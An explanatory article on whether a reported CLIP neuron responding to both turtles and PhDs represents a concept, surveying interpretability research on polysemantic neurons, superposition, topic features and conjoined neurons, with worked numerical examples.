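# Does a neuron that responds to both turtles and PhDs represent a concept?

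## The turtle-and-PhD neuron and the terms needed to discuss it

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out one number. Interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks work, often starts with single neurons. Researchers look for the inputs that raise a neuron's output and try to describe what those inputs have in common. Sometimes this is easy, as when a neuron in an image network responds to dogs and little else. Other neurons respond strongly to two or more things with no obvious connection, which makes it unclear what, if anything, they represent.

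A neuron in CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced in January 2021, reportedly responds to both turtles and PhDs. It is known mainly through an online comment. In January 2025, users of the forum Hacker News were discussing an article in the science magazine Quanta about concept cells, which are neurons in the human brain that respond to one person, place or thing across pictures, written names and speech. In the thread, *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories*, the user AIorNot suggested that language models contain the same thing and linked to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a research article on CLIP by Goh, Olah and colleagues. Another user, aithrowawaycomm, disagreed and quoted the researchers' warning that the term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into their findings. The commenter gave the "turtle+PhD"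 neuron as a good example, saying that it combines loosely related ideas about turtles and academia "without actually being a coherent concept".

### What is known about the neuron

Very little is known about the turtle-and-PhD neuron. The running text of the CLIP article does not mention it. The only turtle there is a 3D-printed one that image classifiers mistake for a rifle, which Goh and colleagues mention when discussing ways to fool such models. The label most likely comes from the article's first figure, an interactive chart of selected neurons from four CLIP models. The researchers sorted these neurons by hand into families such as regions, emotions, holidays and brands. One family has the heading "Polysemantic Neurons", and a neuron for turtles and PhDs would fit there. But there is no confirmation that the label appears in the figure, and the comment is the only known source for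 it.

The commenter did not give the neuron's number or say which of the four models it is in. With a number, anyone could once have looked it up in OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online collection of visualizations that the figure's neurons linked to. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), reports that *Microscope* is no longer available. Bocini built a replacement for one of the CLIP models and tested ten of that model's neurons in detail, including neurons for fire, sailboats, mushrooms and Donald Trump. None of the ten was for turtles or PhDs.

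No known study examines the turtle-and-PhD neuron itself. There are no public measurements of which topic activates it more, or of whether "PhD" means the written letters, people in graduation gowns or something else. There is also no documented reason why one neuron would respond to both topics. Any argument about what the neuron represents therefore has to rely on evidence from other neurons.

### CLIP and what its neurons compute

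CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. It learned from 400 million images (Fortune, 2021) and consists of a vision network, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a language network, which does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption get similar lists, while an image and another image's caption get different ones. A user can then sort pictures into new categories by writing a description of each category and seeing which description best matches each picture.

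The neurons at issue are on the vision side of CLIP. A neuron there multiplies each number it receives by a weight fixed in training, adds up the results, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. It does this at many positions across the picture. In the model that Bocini studied, the last layer before the final pooling step has 2,560 neurons and a grid of 9 by 9 positions, so each neuron produces 81 numbers for one image. Bocini keeps the largest as the neuron's response, or activation, which counts as strong or weak only relative to that neuron's usual range. Later steps combine the 2,560 grids into a list of 640 numbers, which CLIP compares with the list for a caption. A label such as "turtle" is a short description that somebody attaches to a neuron after looking at what activates it, and is not part of CLIP's calculation.

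CLIP's vision side also responds to writing in pictures, which matters for a neuron that may respond to the letters "PhD". In its summary of the research, OpenAI describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. Goh and colleagues also found a yellow neuron that fires for images of the words "banana" and "lemon" as well as for the colour. A neuron that responds to very different-looking inputs is therefore not necessarily responding to several subjects, since a photograph and a word can have the same subject.

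A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it need not have its own neuron. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lies in a direction, which is a combination of many neurons, or in some more complicated structure. A concept is a coherent category that can be recognised across different instances. The dispute about the turtle neuron is partly about how strict that standard should be.

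### How researchers look at a neuron

The simplest tool is dataset examples. Researchers run a large collection of real images through the network and pick out those that activate the neuron most. The method's strength is that it uses real images, but a photograph contains many things, and the activation alone does not show which of them caused it.

Feature visualization instead creates an artificial image that activates the neuron very strongly. The researcher starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page, gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The images for neurons in its early layers show lines and curves in particular positions, while those for neurons in its late layers show whole digits.

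The method works less well on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image. Goh and colleagues report that the optimisation then tends either to draw everything at once, which yields nonsense, or to show one kind of image and miss the others. Their remedy, faceted feature visualization, steers the picture towards a theme such as faces, logos or text. They collect images on the theme and train a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the network's lower layers. Then, instead of maximising only the neuron's activation f(g(x)), where g(x) stands for the lower-layer values that image x produces and f for the rest of the calculation, they maximise

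f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where w holds the classifier's weights. The bracket multiplies each lower-layer value by its local influence on the neuron, so the extra term rewards evidence of the theme only where that evidence also bears on the neuron. For CLIP the researchers added a third tool: they turned English words into images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

These tools can sometimes show whether a strange pairing is real. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a well-known neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces a complete cat's head, whiskers included, and separately the chrome and corners of a car. Goh and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the neuron detects a shape common to both, even though headlights look a little like eyes. A neuron that responds strongly to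 two or more apparently unrelated features, as this one does, is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic. No comparable pictures are on record for turtles and PhDs.

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer, the layer their article is about. They judged 38 of them interpretable (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%). Another nine (18%) were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, meaning that each of the things the neuron responded to made sense taken alone. The researchers could not interpret the remaining three (6%). If the commenter's description is accurate, the turtle neuron is of the same kind as these nine. Nine out of 50 gives only a rough estimate of how common such neurons are (the usual approximation gives an interval of about 7% to 29%), but even 7% of the layer's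 2,560 neurons would be well over a hundred.

The count also depends on the method. Goh and colleagues relied on their own judgement of the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, an ICLR 2025 paper, instead traces each neuron's influence through later parts of the network to the output and describes that influence with a small set of texts. By this measure, neurons are ordinarily polysemantic, and each corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron can push the output towards several subjects even when one subject dominates the images that activate it most.

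### Associated stimuli and separate topics

The passage that the Hacker News commenter quoted is about a different kind of neuron from the turtle neuron. Just before that passage, Goh and colleagues describe neurons that have one clear subject but also fire, more weakly, for associated stimuli, which are things connected with that subject. Their Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron also fires for images of breakfast. The researchers compare such a neuron to a landscape of associations, in which the person it mainly responds to is the tallest peak. Because the response falls off gradually, they hesitate to equate these neurons with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds in a highly specific way to one complex thing. They prefer to think of them as tracking something like a topic.

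A polysemantic neuron has more than one peak. One neuron in the article responds to both waste containers and necklaces, and another responds to both actors and velociraptors. Necklaces are not associated with waste containers in the way that breakfast is associated with morning. Goh and colleagues discuss polysemantic neurons later in the article, where they consider other explanations and do not extend the comparison with topics to these neurons.

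The commenter is right that the researchers were wary of the term "concept neurons", but they were wary because such neurons also respond weakly to related things. That reason does not apply to a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects. Nobody seems to have published the measurement that would show which kind the turtle neuron is. If PhDs activate it about as strongly as turtles do, it has two peaks, and the quoted passage is not about it. If PhDs activate it only weakly, they could be an associated stimulus, though we would then expect some connection between PhDs and turtles. The commenter calls the ideas "loosely-related" but does not say how they are related.

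The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. Goh and colleagues mention an angel neuron that responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Pairing angels with California seems arbitrary until someone points to the city's name. Turtles and PhDs might have a similar link that nobody has noticed, or they might have none.

Examining earlier layers of the network can help where the images do not. In *CLIP Enrichment Circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan describe a neuron in a smaller CLIP model that combines the written word "you" with bloody wounds. In this type of network, the value of a final-layer neuron is the sum of one contribution carried over from an earlier layer and one newly computed. The carried-over part of this neuron appeared to detect "you", and the new part mainly detected wounds. On the picture optimised for the final neuron, the carried-over part supplied 99.66%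 of the activation, and the dataset examples all showed "you". Hough, Liu and Ryan doubted that this measurement was reliable, and they did not know why the network had combined the two subjects. But they showed that the subjects reached the neuron by different routes, which no one has shown for turtles and PhDs.

Three views of the turtle-and-PhD neuron are therefore possible. It may be an example of superposition, in which turtles and PhDs are separate features that share a neuron because the network represents more features than it has neurons. The commenter holds the topic view, that the neuron tracks a loose cluster of things that tend to occur together, and that this cluster has no sharp boundary. Or the neuron may represent a single coherent concept that people have no name for, with "turtle" and "PhD" as two partial descriptions of it.

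## The view that two unrelated features share one neuron

On the first view, CLIP has separate features for turtles and for PhDs, each a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the turtle-and-PhD neuron is part of both patterns. The patterns differ at other neurons, so later layers can distinguish the two subjects by using those neurons as well. If that is right, the neuron does not represent a concept by itself, just as the letter T has no meaning by itself although it helps to spell both "turtle" and "doctorate".

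CLIP's training makes it plausible that two unrelated features share one neuron. Pictures of turtles and of doctoral graduates come with different captions, so they need different lists of numbers. A neuron that responds equally to both cannot distinguish them, so if CLIP does tell turtles from PhDs, other neurons must help. The captions of its 400 million training images probably also mention far more things than 2,560 neurons could represent with one neuron each, and CLIP can recognise San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron.

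In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so the patterns overlap and some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, to register three things: turtles, PhDs and ladders. A turtle produces the activations (1,0), meaning that A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. A PhD produces (1,1) and a ladder produces (0,1). If a picture contains more than one of these things, their activations add up. Each thing appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others.

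Suppose a researcher looks only at neuron A and sees it output 1. The picture is equally likely to contain a turtle or a PhD. The neuron's dataset examples would be a mixture of the two, and the researcher would call it polysemantic. Neuron B resolves most of the ambiguity. If A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, the picture contains a turtle. If both output 1, it almost certainly contains a PhD. The exception is a picture with a turtle and a ladder but no PhD, which also gives (1,1). The probabilities are:

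- PhD alone: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.009801
- turtle and ladder, no PhD: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099

The first is 99 times as likely as the second, so (1,1) means PhD 99 times in 100. Every other combination gives a unique pair of values; a turtle with a PhD, for example, gives (2,1).

The layer therefore stores three features in two neurons, with rare mistakes that become more frequent as the features appear more often. If each feature is present with probability p, the pattern (1,1) means PhD with probability 1 − p. That is 99% for p = 1%, 80% for p = 20%, and 50% for p = 50%. The scheme therefore works only with sparse features, which are features absent from most inputs.

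*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), counts features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder (a rule for reading the features back from the activations) recovers each of them to a chosen accuracy. The survey measures accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In the example, a decoder that always reads (1,1) as "PhD" makes an error with probability 0.000099 on each feature. The variance of each feature is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so R² is 0.99 for turtles, PhDs and ladders.

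The odds change if the features are correlated. Suppose turtles and ladders still each appear in 1% of pictures, but one turtle picture in ten also shows a ladder. Then (1,1) means PhD only 91% of the time. The figure falls to 67% if half of turtle pictures show a ladder, and to 50% if turtles and ladders always appear together, which makes (1,1) equally likely to mean a PhD or a turtle with a ladder. A correlation between turtles and PhDs would cause less ambiguity, since the two together produce a distinct pattern, (2,1). But if they always appeared together, there would be little reason to store them separately.

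The errors depend on how often a turtle and a ladder appear in the same picture, even if that is no more often than chance. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into features. It argues that their units become polysemantic when features often occur together, even if those features aren't positively correlated.

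### Superposition in small trained networks

The example shows that sharing neurons can pay, but somebody designed its code by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such codes. They gave small networks artificial inputs made of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the input x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it:

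x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W gives one feature's direction, b holds constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The network had five features to represent and room for only two numbers, and it represented more of the features when they were often absent. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had room for.

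For the version without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the error that training minimises:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, while the second grows as their directions overlap, which is known as interference. Without a ReLU, interference from an extra feature always increases the second sum at least as much as representing that feature reduces the first. With a ReLU, some interference causes no error. If a single feature is present and the overlap pushes another feature's reconstruction below zero, the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value. This happens often with sparse inputs because they rarely contain several features at once.

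One of their experiments resembles the turtle neuron more closely, because it also applies a ReLU to the hidden numbers, as CLIP does to its neurons. It used ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were present roughly 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three features in a binary code, much like A and B above. When they were present 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic. Turtles and PhDs presumably appear in far fewer than 8% of CLIP's training images.

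That comparison should not be given much weight, though. For each sparsity level, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error, so the neat codes are the best solutions and may not be typical. The hidden ReLU also served no purpose in the task, and the networks bypassed it where possible. The researchers write that it is very unclear what applies to real networks. Their experiments do establish that ordinary training can produce superposition and that sparsity encourages it.

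### When the shared features are related

The toy networks treated related features differently from unrelated ones, which matters because the Hacker News commenter called turtles and academia "loosely-related". For features that tend to appear together, Elhage and colleagues found that the networks tended to use perpendicular directions if there was room, place the features side by side if there was not, and merge them if there was too little room even for that.

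When a network has room for only one of two correlated features, a and b, it merges them by representing the combination (a + b)/√2 and dropping (a − b)/√2. This keeps the total amount of a and b but loses the information about which of them was present. One experiment used three pairs of features and two hidden numbers, and the two members of a pair were always present or absent together. When each pair was present in at most 5% of inputs, all six features kept their own directions. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged. At 25% to 50%, all three pairs merged.

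If CLIP had merged turtles and PhDs, no later layer could separate them, and the neuron would represent a single broader feature rather than two features sharing a neuron. The toy results give little reason to expect this, because merging requires features that are fairly common and strongly correlated, and turtles and PhDs seem to be neither, though nobody has published how often they occur together in CLIP's training data. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), one can "confidently" call a neuron polysemantic if the features it combines are independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data.

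Features that never appeared together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This result does not quite support the superposition view of a neuron that responds to both turtles and PhDs, even though the two rarely appear in the same picture. When two features point in opposite directions along one neuron, one raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it. A CLIP neuron cannot output a negative number, so it would respond to only one of them. A neuron that rises for both needs a code more like the (1,0) and (1,1) of the worked example.

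More recent work suggests that related features can overlap without either being lost. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. Words that occur together can help to reconstruct each other. For example, "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas", which is often correct. If all twelve months appear in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out.

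With only 200 hidden numbers, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened when the researchers allowed 800 numbers, and returned when they added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to a difference in weight size between two solutions. The squared weights sum to roughly the number of features if a network keeps features apart and filters out the interference, but only to about the number of hidden dimensions if it exploits the correlations. They say their result differs from the earlier one because Elhage and colleagues used isolated correlated pairs, which collapse onto the same point under compression, while the correlations in real text have a richer structure.

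Even if someone found a relation between turtles and PhDs, it would not settle whether CLIP stores them separately. CLIP could have merged them, or it could have given them overlapping directions because the overlap was useful and still be able to distinguish them.

### Sharing by accident

According to the superposition hypothesis, features share neurons because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and trace it to the random weights at the start of training.

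In Lecomte and colleagues' basic model, each feature starts out slightly better matched to some neurons than to others. Training strengthens the match, while a penalty on the total size of the weights removes the weaker ones, until a single neuron represents the feature. Two features sometimes start with the same best neuron. With m neurons, the chance of this is 1/m for any given pair, and n features form about n²/2 pairs. About half of the pairs that start with the same best neuron still share it after training, which leaves roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. In experiments over this range, the counts followed the formula fairly closely. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect to the penalty.

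The result depends on a simplified training set in which each input contained exactly one feature. If two features sometimes appeared together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. The researchers accept this but think most unrelated features appear together very rarely, which is probably true of turtles and PhDs. Also, in the basic model, the collisions that survive are those in which one feature raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it. The model therefore shows that training can leave a pairing in place for no good reason, but it does not reproduce a neuron that rises for both subjects.

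If the turtle neuron arose by accident, training CLIP again from different random weights should pair turtles with something else. Elhage and colleagues considered using such comparisons to detect polysemantic neurons, but warned that correlations in the data strongly influence which features end up together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports this warning. It compares the angles between features across ten small networks trained under the same conditions. The arrangements agreed only weakly between networks when the features were uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.17 to 0.18), but strongly when all the features were correlated with one another (0.80 to 0.92).

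Someone could therefore look for a second turtle-and-PhD neuron in the other CLIP models. Finding none would suggest that the pairing is due to chance, while finding one would suggest that something in the data links the two subjects. A second neuron still would not show whether CLIP stores them as two features or as one. No one seems to have made this comparison.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known attempt to rule out a shared property is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which discusses neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces separate images of cats and cars, which is evidence against a shared shape and shows that the neuron does not require both subjects at once.

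AISafety.info also considers whether the neuron detects sleekness rather than a shape. If so, images of other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it strongly. According to the article, researchers have tested similar neurons this way and found only cats and cars. The article does not identify the experiments or give any figures, so this evidence is weaker than the visualizations, which anyone can inspect.

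Even a careful version of the test can rule out only properties that someone has proposed. After sleekness is rejected, the neuron might still respond to another property that cat faces, cat legs and car fronts share and that snakes and ferrets lack, which could be hard to find by looking at pictures. The search for strongly activating images can also miss some kinds of image, as Goh and colleagues found with CLIP. The link may also lie in language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in language models that standard measures flag as polysemantic. Among inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word form. Since CLIP can read, a test that uses only photographs could miss a connection of that kind.

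Slowness would be one obvious candidate for what turtles and PhDs have in common. Researchers could test the neuron on snails, sloths and traffic jams. A weak response would count against slowness, but it would not rule out other shared features.

A more direct approach is to check whether the two subjects reach the neuron separately. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons in image models by their circuits, the groups of earlier neurons responsible for a given response. One neuron in the classifier ResNet50 responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Dreyer reports that sorting images by circuit separates such subjects better than sorting them by neuron activations. Separate circuits are good evidence that a neuron combines things the network had already distinguished, but they don't rule out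 that there is a reason for the combination.

The second of those ResNet50 neurons is partly coherent. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, and only the birds seem unrelated.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even if further tests showed that turtles and PhDs are separate features in CLIP, that would not show that superposition explains the neuron. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that polysemanticity in general is an observation about neurons, and that superposition is one explanation for it. He gave three others.

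In the first case, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features do not line up with individual neurons. For example, suppose two neurons represent a turtle as (1,0) and a PhD as (0,1). Rotating both by 45 degrees moves the turtle to about (0.71, 0.71) and the PhD to about (−0.71, 0.71), so the second neuron responds to both. The two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers the original coordinates. Shi and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they define superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and attributes polysemantic neurons, such as the lipstick-and-boar one, to this kind of change of coordinates.

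One reply is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors aligning features with neurons during training. Chan agrees but thinks this effect may be weak for sparse features, because sharing a neuron causes problems only when both features are present. He also doubts that this first explanation covers the most obvious cases in language models, where a neuron responds to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

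He adds an example in which the neuron has a good reason to mix its inputs. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A neuron that helps compute the first term fires when x is large and also when y is large. The problem has only two dimensions, so there is no superposition, and the real feature is arguably x + y. Someone who varied one number at a time might still call the neuron polysemantic.

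Chan's second alternative is that the network represents some features non-linearly, so that a feature is not simply a direction with a strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) provides some evidence for this from InceptionV1. Multiplying all the activations in one layer by the same factor changed what later layers represented. If features were only directions, this should have changed their strength but not their meaning. Chan still thinks that networks represent most information linearly, because simple linear methods for reading and changing it work so well.

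The third alternative is that there are no meaningful features. A network can in principle memorise its data in something like a lookup table, using combinations of neurons as arbitrary codes. Chan considers the known constructions too artificial for training to produce, since many need extremely large or small weights. But he thinks something similar is still possible when a network memorises a large amount of evenly distributed data.

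Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and he says he has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models. But he objects to treating polysemanticity as proof of superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, proof would involve showing that feature directions overlap and that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons. A list of neuron labels does not establish either condition, however long it is.

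The commenter's conclusion that the turtle neuron is not a coherent concept does not require superposition. Two separate features would still share the neuron if CLIP rotated its features, or if turtles and PhDs ended up on the same neuron by accident. Chan's third alternative would undermine this version of the argument, because there would be no turtle feature or PhD feature. The multiplication example instead suggests a single feature that people describe badly.

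The claim that CLIP stores the two subjects separately is testable. Researchers could try to identify turtles and PhDs from the layer's other 2,559 neurons. A failure with a simple linear test wouldn't settle the question, because such a test could miss features that are there. Shi and colleagues analyze a case in which two sparse features share one dimension in opposite directions. If each is present 1% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both with an R² of about 0.99, while the best linear decoder never gets above 0.5.

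Success would be easier to interpret, but it would show only that CLIP can tell turtles from PhDs. CLIP could do this if the neuron were an arbitrary mixture of the two, or if it responded to something they have in common while other neurons encoded the difference.

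## The view that the neuron tracks a loose topic

On the topic view, the turtle-and-PhD neuron's output measures how strongly a picture belongs to a loose cluster of things that are associated with each other but need not share any property.

Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's neurons with one main subject as "something like the visual version of a topic feature". They expect each one to respond to things that would be close together in a word embedding, which is learned from text and gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Breakfast and morning would be close together, which fits the behaviour of the morning neuron.

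### Why captions might produce topic features

Words about the same subject tend to appear in the same texts, so a model trained on text learns topics. Goh and colleagues expect CLIP's language network to learn topics from captions. Training then pushes the picture's list of numbers towards the caption's list. If the caption's list contains a number for university life, the two networks can agree only if the language network drops that number or the vision network learns to produce it from pixels. The researchers suggest that the vision network learned to produce such numbers. They call this "inverse grounding" because people usually hope that training on images will make a language model less abstract, whereas here training with captions seems to have made a vision model more abstract.

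A broad feature might be useful because the same image can have very different captions. A hypothetical photograph of a woman in a graduation gown could be captioned "She did it!", "Dr. Lopez at last" or "Four years of lab work", and the image doesn't show which one the uploader wrote. A feature that is active for anything to do with finishing a degree fits all three captions fairly well, while one that is active only for gowns fits none of them.

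There is some evidence that CLIP's vision side behaves like a word embedding. Goh and colleagues turned words into images, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. Words with related meanings often had similar activations. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". Word arithmetic also worked in some cases, with king minus man plus woman giving queen, provided the researchers first masked the neurons that respond to spelling. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of activations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". A topic feature can evidently pick up a prejudice as easily as a fact, because both are associations in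 the training text.

The same lists also include neighbours with similar spellings. The list for "France" has "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", and the list for "Xbox" has "Box" and "Lightbox". In an ordinary word embedding, which the researchers print for comparison, the neighbours of France include countries such as Austria and Belgium. CLIP's vision side receives words as pictures, so words that look alike can end up close together even if their meanings are unrelated. A topic in CLIP may therefore depend on spelling as well as meaning.

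The explanation from captions is plausible, but Goh and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results and did not test it by training a comparable model without captions. They also looked at a version of CLIP that learned to predict the words of the caption instead of matching pictures with captions, and its features seemed pretty similar. This suggests that the text matters more than the exact training task. But they allow that earlier vision models may contain similar neurons that nobody has discovered.

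The breadth of a neuron's topic also seems to depend partly on chance. Every CLIP model examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron, and in those models a Europe neuron seems to cover the UK. One model has neurons for three regions of Africa, while others sometimes have a single Africa neuron. Some neurons track a looser topic than a region. The Hitler neuron, for example, also responds to German food, though the connection there is still obvious, unlike any between turtles and PhDs.

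One easy test would be to turn the words "turtle" and "PhD" into images and measure their cosine similarity in the same way. A high value would support the topic view, but a low value would be harder to interpret, because the measure sums over all 2,560 neurons in the layer and one shared neuron could easily have little effect on the total.

### Conjoined neurons

Goh and colleagues noticed that the subjects of CLIP's polysemantic neurons often have "suspicious links". One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The researchers call such subjects conjoined. The subjects overlap superficially in one facet, such as their written names, and the neuron generalises from there in several directions. Spelling seems to be the link in at least two cases. Philadelphia, Philippines and Philip start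 with the same four letters, and "actor" differs from the last five letters of "velociraptor" by one letter.

Conjoined neurons fall between the usual explanations for why a neuron responds to a strange pair of subjects. A neuron that detected only the letters "Phil" would have one simple feature, and calling it polysemantic would be a mistake, whereas one that responded to Philadelphia and the Philippines for no shared reason would have two independent features. A conjoined neuron responds to subjects that are independent in most kinds of picture but easy to confuse in one kind.

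Goh and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might produce this pairing. It could be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the two written words apart. There could still be conditions, such as very large type, in which the network confuses them. Or the pairing could be an efficient way to pack many features into few neurons, which would make conjoined neurons a kind of superposition that favors pairing features that look alike. Saved copies of the network from early in training could test the first explanation by showing whether the neuron responded to the shared letters before it responded to the two subjects. Rendering the words at many sizes could test the second by showing whether the confusion persists. The packing explanation is harder to test, since it predicts only that such pairings do little harm to the network's performance.

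The researchers also say that they haven't ruled out coincidence, because each subject has many facets that could happen to overlap. Suppose each of two subjects has 20 facets, such as its name, colour, shape and associated words. That makes 400 pairs of facets. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of looking like a link, the probability of finding at least one link is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. With five facets each, it is about 22%. These inputs are made up, but the example shows that a link found after the fact is weak evidence unless the search was narrow.

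The written words "turtle" and "PhD" have no letters in common, but links between the two subjects are easy to find with a wider search. "Tortoise" and "doctor" share the letters "tor". The University of Maryland's mascot is a terrapin, a kind of turtle, so photographs of its graduates could show gowns and turtles together. The Maryland link is more interesting because it could occur in real pictures and captions, but there is no evidence that CLIP uses either link.

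A better test would use things that have the proposed link but belong to neither subject. If the letters "tor" join turtles to PhDs, the neuron should respond to images of the words "tractor" and "monitor". If Maryland is the link, the university's name should activate the neuron without a turtle or graduate in the picture. Researchers could also test whether conjoined neurons exist at all. They could shuffle the subjects of many polysemantic neurons into random pairs, mix these with the real pairs, and ask people who don't know which are which to look for links. If people find as many links in the shuffled pairs as in the real ones, the links in the real pairs are probably coincidences. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for CLIP.

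### Chained topics in collections of text

Researchers who study text dealt with loosely connected topics well before CLIP. A topic model is a program that finds a chosen number of topics in a collection of documents, without anyone specifying what the topics are. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the collection's vocabulary, and the program represents each document as a mixture of topics. People interpret a topic by reading its most probable words, much as they interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

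In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether such topics make sense to people. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. To measure coherence, they paid workers to try to spot a word that didn't belong among a topic's top words. The kind of model that usually best predicted the words of unseen documents produced the least coherent topics.

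One topic from the newspaper had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". When the researchers added a word from outside the topic, 87.5% of the workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong. New York articles about legislation may well mention taxis, so the topic could be accurate about the newspaper and still look wrong to a reader. Chang and colleagues also found a modest tendency for topics to be less coherent when their words had more dictionary senses (a correlation of −0.235). One possible reason is that a word with two senses brings words related to each sense into the same topic.

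CLIP's training rewards correct matches between pictures and captions. Like the fitting of a topic model, it does not reward individual parts of the model for making sense to a person. A neuron can therefore track the captions accurately and be useful to the network without being coherent.

A later study examined how topics go wrong. Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, fitted 500 topics to 300,000 grant and journal abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. Two experts judged 148 of the topics. They called a topic good only if its words formed a single coherent concept, and 90 of the topics passed. Of the other 58, they described 23 as chained and 21 as intruded. Another 15 mixed very general terms with very specific ones, and three seemed random. (A topic could have more than one fault.)

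In a chained topic, related pairs link every word to every other word, but some words make no sense together. Mimno and colleagues give the example of a topic with the top words "acids", "fatty" and "nucleic". Fatty acids come from the breakdown of fats, while nucleic acids are the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Both words belong with "acids", but not with each other. An intruded topic either is a good topic with a few stray words or arbitrarily joins two or more unrelated sets of words.

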